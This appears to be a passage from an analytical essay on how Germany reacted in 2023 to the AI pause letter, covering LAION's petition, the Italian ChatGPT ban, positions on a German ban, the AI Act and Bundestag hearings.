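Christoph Meinel, who headed the Hasso Plattner Institute for digital engineering in Potsdam, told the FAZ that Germans should first put their energy into building AI systems, so that they could at least speak from experience. In the passage that Spies translated, he complained of a German tendency to explore the limits and risks in theory and to assume that one could already "regulate everything now". He thought AI was too new and complex for that.

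The passage does not mention the pause letter. Spies used it to illustrate Germany's muted reaction, but Meinel was criticising the habit of regulating early, so his objection applies more to the AI Act than to FLI. However, according to the Hasso-Plattner-Institut (2023), which announced the episode on 19 April, a speaker in the institute's podcast was sceptical of the pause because nobody could stop the development, and society could only try to guide it towards good uses.

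Sascha Lobo, a columnist for Der Spiegel, was more enthusiastic, saying in an interview with the broadcaster ZDF on 6 April that "we" had to embrace AI with full force. Simanowski quoted this with distaste as one of the slogans that politicians and business lobbyists had used to hurry Germany along. He admitted that such slogans come easily in a country whose health offices had sent pandemic data by fax.

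Meinel had a point about experience, since people who have trained a large model are likely to write better rules for training them. But Europe could not wait to catch up before regulating, because its citizens were already using ChatGPT.

LAION had the most detailed plan for catching up. On 29 March, the day the pause letter became news, its *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the EU, the US, the UK, Canada and Australia to build a public research centre for large AI models. Its example was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. The centre would have at least 100,000 specialised chips, about 25 times as many as JUWELS. Its researchers would develop models like GPT-4 and publish them with their training data, under the supervision of democratically elected institutions.

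The petition also proposed safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where experts could study dangerous developments and prepare countermeasures. LAION therefore did not dismiss the FLI letter's concern with safety, and the letter had not proposed a place for this work.

LAION does not name the pause letter in its petition, but in one paragraph it rejects "the recent proposition of decelerating AI research" as understandable but untenable. Given the date, this almost certainly refers to FLI's letter. Much as Krause did, LAION predicts that companies and states would continue in secret while public research fell behind. The rest of the petition is about dependence on a few corporations and would make sense without the letter, so LAION most likely had the plan already and added the paragraph when the letter appeared. Hahn called the petition a "counterpoint",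 and Alek Tarkowski's opinion piece of 13 April for Open Future, *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), presented it as an alternative to the moratorium. Tarkowski himself argued that states should build public alternatives as well as regulate commercial AI.

Hahn explains why LAION was in a hurry. Christoph Schuhmann, a computer science teacher in Hamburg and one of its founders, thought it risky for the world to depend on a few opaque services whose owners could change a model without telling their customers. He believed enough was known to copy GPT-4. Jitsev was more cautious and said that most claims about how it was built were speculation. Hahn also cites a forecast by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, that from 2025 or 2026 the richest companies would probably be too far ahead for others to catch up.

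That forecast is an odd argument against a pause. If the leaders were about to gain a permanent lead, LAION should have welcomed a six-month halt to their progress. The letter's limit would still have allowed LAION to work on its copy of GPT-4. Holger Hoos, who signed the letter, also wanted a CERN for AI. At Stability AI, the company's head, Emad Mostaque, signed the letter, while its head of strategy, David Ha, supported the petition.

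LAION and FLI disagreed mainly over openness. LAION wanted to publish its models so that independent researchers could find their faults, whereas FLI asked in its brief for measures against leaks. Once a model is public, nobody can withdraw it, and anyone with enough computers can train it further. A government that later wanted to halt development would then have to watch many more people than the few companies FLI had in mind. LAION answered that secrecy is dangerous too, because the public has to trust the company's own account of its product. Both arguments are right, and the choice between them depends on how dangerous the model is, which was not very clear for GPT-4.

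openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the page where LAION collected signatures, gives a final count of 3,627, a small fraction of the pause letter's. The same page has a submission date of 1 June 2023 but also a notice that the petitioner did not hand the petition over, and it lists the outcome as a failure. So it is unclear whether any government ever received it.

In the comments there, some opponents accused LAION of building its datasets from artists' work without permission, and others thought spreading powerful models was reckless. Thomas Dietterich from Oregon liked the idea of a public computing centre but thought the petition oversold large language models, whose output he considered too untruthful for most uses. He wanted funding for a wider range of approaches. Schmid similarly told Jungkunz that research should combine machine learning with methods based on explicit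 knowledge.

Europe's dependence was a good reason to spend public money on AI, but it was a much weaker argument against a pause aimed at the companies Europe depended on.

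## How the debate met the political argument over banning ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter became news, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had temporarily banned the chatbot and opened an investigation. By the following Monday, Germans were asking whether their own authorities could ban it too, and for most of April the country debated both a ChatGPT ban and the pause proposed in the letter.

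### From Italy to Germany

The Garante acted after a data leak. According to the US broadcaster VOA, some ChatGPT users had seen excerpts from other people's conversations, and the leak had exposed names, billing addresses and parts of credit card numbers for nine hours. The Garante also accused OpenAI of not checking that its users were at least 13. None of these complaints concerned how powerful GPT-4 was or what might come after it.

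On 3 April Handelsblatt reported that the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) considered similar action possible in Germany "in principle" but a matter for the federal states. Accounts of the article differ on who said this. VOA quotes the commissioner, Ulrich Kelber. *Germany could ban ChatGPT* (2023), a news report from the same day, attributes nearly the same sentence to his spokeswoman, and the website Vietnam Insiders attributes it to a representative. It was probably the spokeswoman, because journalists often shorten "a spokeswoman for Kelber" to "Kelber" and have little reason to invent a spokeswoman. Either way, it was his office's position, and the office had no plans for a ban.

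The states were responsible because their data protection authorities supervise private companies, while the BfDI mainly supervises federal bodies. Under EU rules, a technology company usually deals with one lead regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. OpenAI had no office in the EU, so Italy could act alone, and in theory a German state could too.

Germany's state data protection authorities chose to question OpenAI first. Thuringia's commissioner pointed out the states' responsibility in a press release on 14 April (TLfDI, *ChatGPT*, 2023). Ten days later, AFP's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the state authorities had drawn up a questionnaire for OpenAI, with answers due by 11 June. Marit Hansen, the commissioner for Schleswig-Holstein, wanted to know whether OpenAI had assessed the risks to people's data and had them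 under control. Italians were able to use ChatGPT again from the end of April. The German inquiry was still running in November, according to the law firm Loschelder (2023).

Der Spiegel also covered the German side of the story. Huy, Lenk and colleagues (2023), members of parliament for the far-right AfD, cited one of its articles in their parliamentary question *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* as evidence that a debate about blocking ChatGPT had flared up in Germany. The article's web address includes the German words for "data protection trouble looms in Germany too", possibly as a question, but doesn't show whether Der Spiegel supported a block.

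### Bitkom and Wissing reject a ban

The industry association Bitkom responded on 11 April with a telephone survey of 603 companies with at least 20 employees, *ChatGPT & Co.: Jedes sechste Unternehmen plant KI-Einsatz zur Textgenerierung* (2023). None officially used text generators such as ChatGPT yet, but 17% planned to, another 23% could imagine it, 29% ruled it out and 25% had not thought about it. A majority (56%) saw the technology as the biggest digital revolution since the smartphone, while 40% thought it was hype that would soon pass. About half (51%) thought companies might need fewer staff.

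Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, complained that the "Verbotsdiskussion" (talk of bans) started by the federal commissioner, Kelber, was going in completely the wrong direction. That was a little unfair to Kelber, whose office had only described what the law allowed. None of the survey's published figures concern a ban, so they don't show that companies agreed with Berg, and 58% of the companies expected new challenges, for example with data protection. The survey gave more support to his other demand, that Germany should develop more AI itself, since 74% thought text generators were making the country more dependent on foreign technology companies.

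Volker Wissing, the digital minister, took the same side as Berg on 16 April in an interview with the Sunday tabloid Bild am Sonntag. His party, the FDP, published the full text as *WISSING-Interview* (2023). The interviewers said Italy had already regulated strictly and had forbidden ChatGPT to use Italians' data. Wissing replied that if every European country did this, nobody would develop AI applications in Europe, and people would be left with Chinese and American systems. He called a ban "der völlig falsche Weg" (the completely wrong way).

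Wissing did not explain how blocking an American chatbot would stop Europeans from building their own. A block might even have helped European developers by leaving them some customers. His argument works only if those developers would face the same legal objections, for instance because they also trained their models on personal data from the web. That was quite likely, but it was a reason to clarify the law for everyone, which a regulator can do while still acting against OpenAI.

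He did ask for a European law that would allow AI only if it respected values such as democracy, transparency and neutrality, and he said this must not take years again. His views predated both the letter and the Italian block. On 9 March, the federal government answered a parliamentary question whose preface mentions his meeting with OpenAI in the US and cites a press report that he rejected strict regulation and preferred transparency and certification (Bundesregierung, 2023).

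Three German data protection and digital policy specialists took a position between Wissing and the Garante. In *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, Brink, Schwartmann and Voss (2023) called the Italian block premature because regulators did not yet clearly understand the product. Stefan Brink was a former state data protection commissioner, and Axel Voss was negotiating the AI Act for the conservative group in the European Parliament. The three asked OpenAI where its training data came from, what it did with users' entries, how it planned to make money and who was liable for false answers. Although they opposed a blanket ban, they ended by impatiently asking for a prompt reply so that nobody would have to prohibit the service or impose fines, a threat that depended on a ban remaining possible.

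### Two different ways to stop AI

The pause letter and the Italian order had little in common beyond the idea of stopping something:

| | Pause letter | Data protection order |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | An existing service, or its use of personal data, in one country |
| Who acts | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | An independent data protection authority |
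| Grounds | Dangers of future systems | Suspected breaches of existing law |
| When it ends | After at least six months | When the company has satisfied the authority |
| Effect on ChatGPT users | None | They lose access |

Blocking ChatGPT in Germany would not have addressed the Future of Life Institute's main fear, because OpenAI could still have trained a successor to GPT-4 in California. A pause in training would have left the data leak and the missing age checks unresolved.

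The two arguments can overlap on the training of models. In BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2023), a written statement to parliament, Kelber pointed out that data protection law applies from the moment a developer first uses personal data, including for training. An authority might therefore object to a training run because of the data used, but it would not object to a far more powerful model whose developer had obtained the data lawfully.

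Commentators nevertheless conflated the pause letter with the argument over banning ChatGPT. On 4 April the Swiss data protection commissioner published a short notice on using ChatGPT, and the legal website datenrecht.ch suggested that both the letter and the Italian ban had prompted it. The site said the letter concerned systems beyond "ChatGPT-4", confusing the chatbot's name with the model's. The Munich film school's lecture slides discussed the letter under the title "Verbot von ChatGPT?" (a ban on ChatGPT?). The All About Industries article's German headline, apparently preserved in its web address, mentioned "Gegenwind" (headwind) for ChatGPT and a moratorium on AI development.

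Politicians were less likely to confuse the two, mainly because they did not discuss the letter. The Bild am Sonntag interviewers asked Wissing about Italy and not about the letter, so his remark does not show what he thought of a pause in training. Neither Berg, who blamed the BfDI for the talk of bans, nor Brink and colleagues mentioned the Future of Life Institute. Huy and colleagues made a different mistake. They asked whether the German government could block ChatGPT as the Italian government had, but in Italy an independent authority had acted, not the government.

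In April the lawyer Axel Spies wrote that no German politician had called for a moratorium. He thought one would not fit the governing parties' 2021 coalition agreement, which treated AI as a key field for the future. Wissing's interview and the letter that Voss signed are consistent with his claim that no politician had called for one. The debate in the Bundestag, the German parliament, is too, since members were still asking about data protection, funding and the AI Act in May and June. These documents cover only a few of Germany's many federal, state and European politicians, so Spies may have missed somebody, but his observation holds up as a description of the main political debate. His contrast between the Italian block and German restraint was misleading, because the Garante had not called for a moratorium on training either.

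### What the AI Act would do about ChatGPT

Those who opposed a ban could point to the AI Act, but in April its negotiators had not agreed on what to do about systems like ChatGPT. The draft assigned each system a risk class based on its intended use, so software for selecting job applicants, for example, would face strict rules. General-purpose AI has no single use to classify, because the same language model can write a birthday card or assess an applicant, and its developer may not know which a customer plans to do.

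Spies reported that a political deal seemed close but that this was one of the main obstacles. Even AI with a definite purpose was hard to classify. He cited a study by the Applied AI Initiative in which 18% of the systems examined were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear.

Muller (2023), who headed the organisation ALLAI, wrote in her *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* that proposals ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the law to giving it a separate status. At a hearing in May, the FDP politician Maximilian Funke-Kaiser summarised the history of the drafts (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023). He said the European Commission's original proposal had not covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The member states wanted to let the Commission write rules for it after the law had passed, while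 the European Parliament wanted more detailed rules in the law itself.

Leading members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered the Future of Life Institute with their own open letter. Pegah Maham, who led the AI team at a Berlin think tank, summarised it on 27 April in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's online discussion *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?* The MEPs considered the call for a pause unnecessarily alarmist, but took it as another signal that AI needed serious political attention. They agreed that the technology was moving very fast, wanted rules to keep very powerful AI "human-centric, safe, and trustworthy", and proposed a global AI summit.

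Maham also described a leaked version of the Parliament's plans for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Developers would have to test for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and reduce them with help from independent experts. They would also have to document any risks they could not remove. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for outside experts, so on this point the Parliament was moving closer to the institute's position without imposing a pause.

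Maham's guest was Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president. He complained that some people had misread the letter as a demand to "just stop everything". He said he was worried about what would come quite soon after GPT-4, not that GPT-4 itself would wipe people out. He compared AI with vaccines, which no company may launch in Germany without testing and approval. He also compared it with a nuclear reactor on Alexanderplatz in central Berlin, which nobody could build without first showing the authorities that it was safe.

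The vaccine comparison is a better argument for the AI Act than for a pause. Companies need approval before they can sell a vaccine, and the Act would similarly set conditions for offering AI in Europe. Maham thought this might influence research elsewhere, because American developers wanted European customers. The reactor comparison is closer to the letter's concern, since a reactor can be dangerous before its operator sells any electricity. If a model could already cause serious harm in the laboratory, rules for the European market would come too late.

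Tegmark also answered people who, like Wissing, feared that rules might go too far. He said carmakers had once opposed seat belts as bad for innovation, but car sales grew after the law required them because people began to see driving as safe. He gave no figures, and sales may have grown for other reasons. His better point was that one company's disaster can ruin an entire industry. Germany was just closing its last nuclear reactors, although the accident that had turned opinion against them happened in Fukushima. That also suggests a European law would not protect European companies from the consequences of an American accident.

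### The Bundestag takes up the letter

The Bundestag's technology assessment office published a guide on 21 April, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* by Albrecht (2023). Albrecht wanted to help members of parliament see past the hype, which he thought could distract them from the conditions under which companies developed such systems. A few private companies were increasingly dominating the field while public research lost importance. In his summary he warned about false information, discrimination, fraud and disinformation, and noted that tools for detecting AI-written text were not yet effective enough. He did not list a loss of human control among the risks there. He recommended neither a pause nor a block, and considered international rules such as the AI Act especially suitable.

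Albrecht also recorded that somebody had already used ChatGPT to help write the official answer to a question from Nicole Gohlke, a member of the German parliament, and had disclosed this only afterwards.

The education committee discussed ChatGPT on 26 April, with Albrecht's paper as its starting point. The digital committee followed with a hearing on generative AI on 24 May. This time the Bundestag asked the experts about the pause letter, with question 10 covering their stance on it and how far they shared its concerns.

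Kelber's written answer, dated 22 May, is the clearest judgement of the letter by a German official. He agreed with its calls for strong regulation, competent supervisors, transparency, liability and the labelling of AI-generated content. He was glad it had started a broad public debate, which he did not want to leave to technology entrepreneurs without a democratic mandate. But he doubted that a six-month moratorium would achieve much unless somebody coordinated the work on its goals. He also disliked the idea that society should "adapt" to AI, because he thought AI should serve the public.

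Kelber rejected the claim that nobody could reliably control AI systems, arguing that regulation and supervision made them controllable. He and the Future of Life Institute meant different kinds of control. A regulator can order a company to switch a system off or fine it for breaking the law. The letter was about whether developers could control their own systems, and a fine does not settle that. Kelber's answer is sufficient for ChatGPT, but it works for future systems only if they remain as easy to switch off.

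Nobody mentioned the letter during the two-hour hearing. Kelber said that he had asked ChatGPT for his own CV and that it had described him, a computer scientist, as a lawyer. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, complained that vague and changing drafts of the AI Act were making his customers hesitate. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, warned that only Google and Microsoft might be able to afford to comply. Two members of parliament asked whether Europe should take more time over the law.

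Catelijne Muller made the argument closest to the letter's. She said that if engineers could not build a car with brakes, people would give up the car, not the brakes. Most people had not known about these AI systems three months earlier, she argued, so society could wait until developers had improved them and lawmakers had agreed on rules. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party asked her whether authorities should examine high-risk systems and foundation models before release, noting that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested this to the US Senate. Muller said they should. The draft AI Act let most developers of high-risk systems assess those systems themselves.

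The government answered the AfD's question about ChatGPT in June. Its reply, *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (Bundesregierung, 2023), confirmed that European data protection law applied to OpenAI and left any action against the company to the independent supervisory authorities. When asked whether it planned a block, the government gave almost the same answer, adding only that other authorities might also be responsible. The decision on which Wissing gave his opinion in April was therefore not his to make. Meanwhile, his ministry was testing such tools with a small group of staff to work out rules for wider use.

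The EU reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the law has been in force since August 2024. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, but it does not require anyone to pause training.
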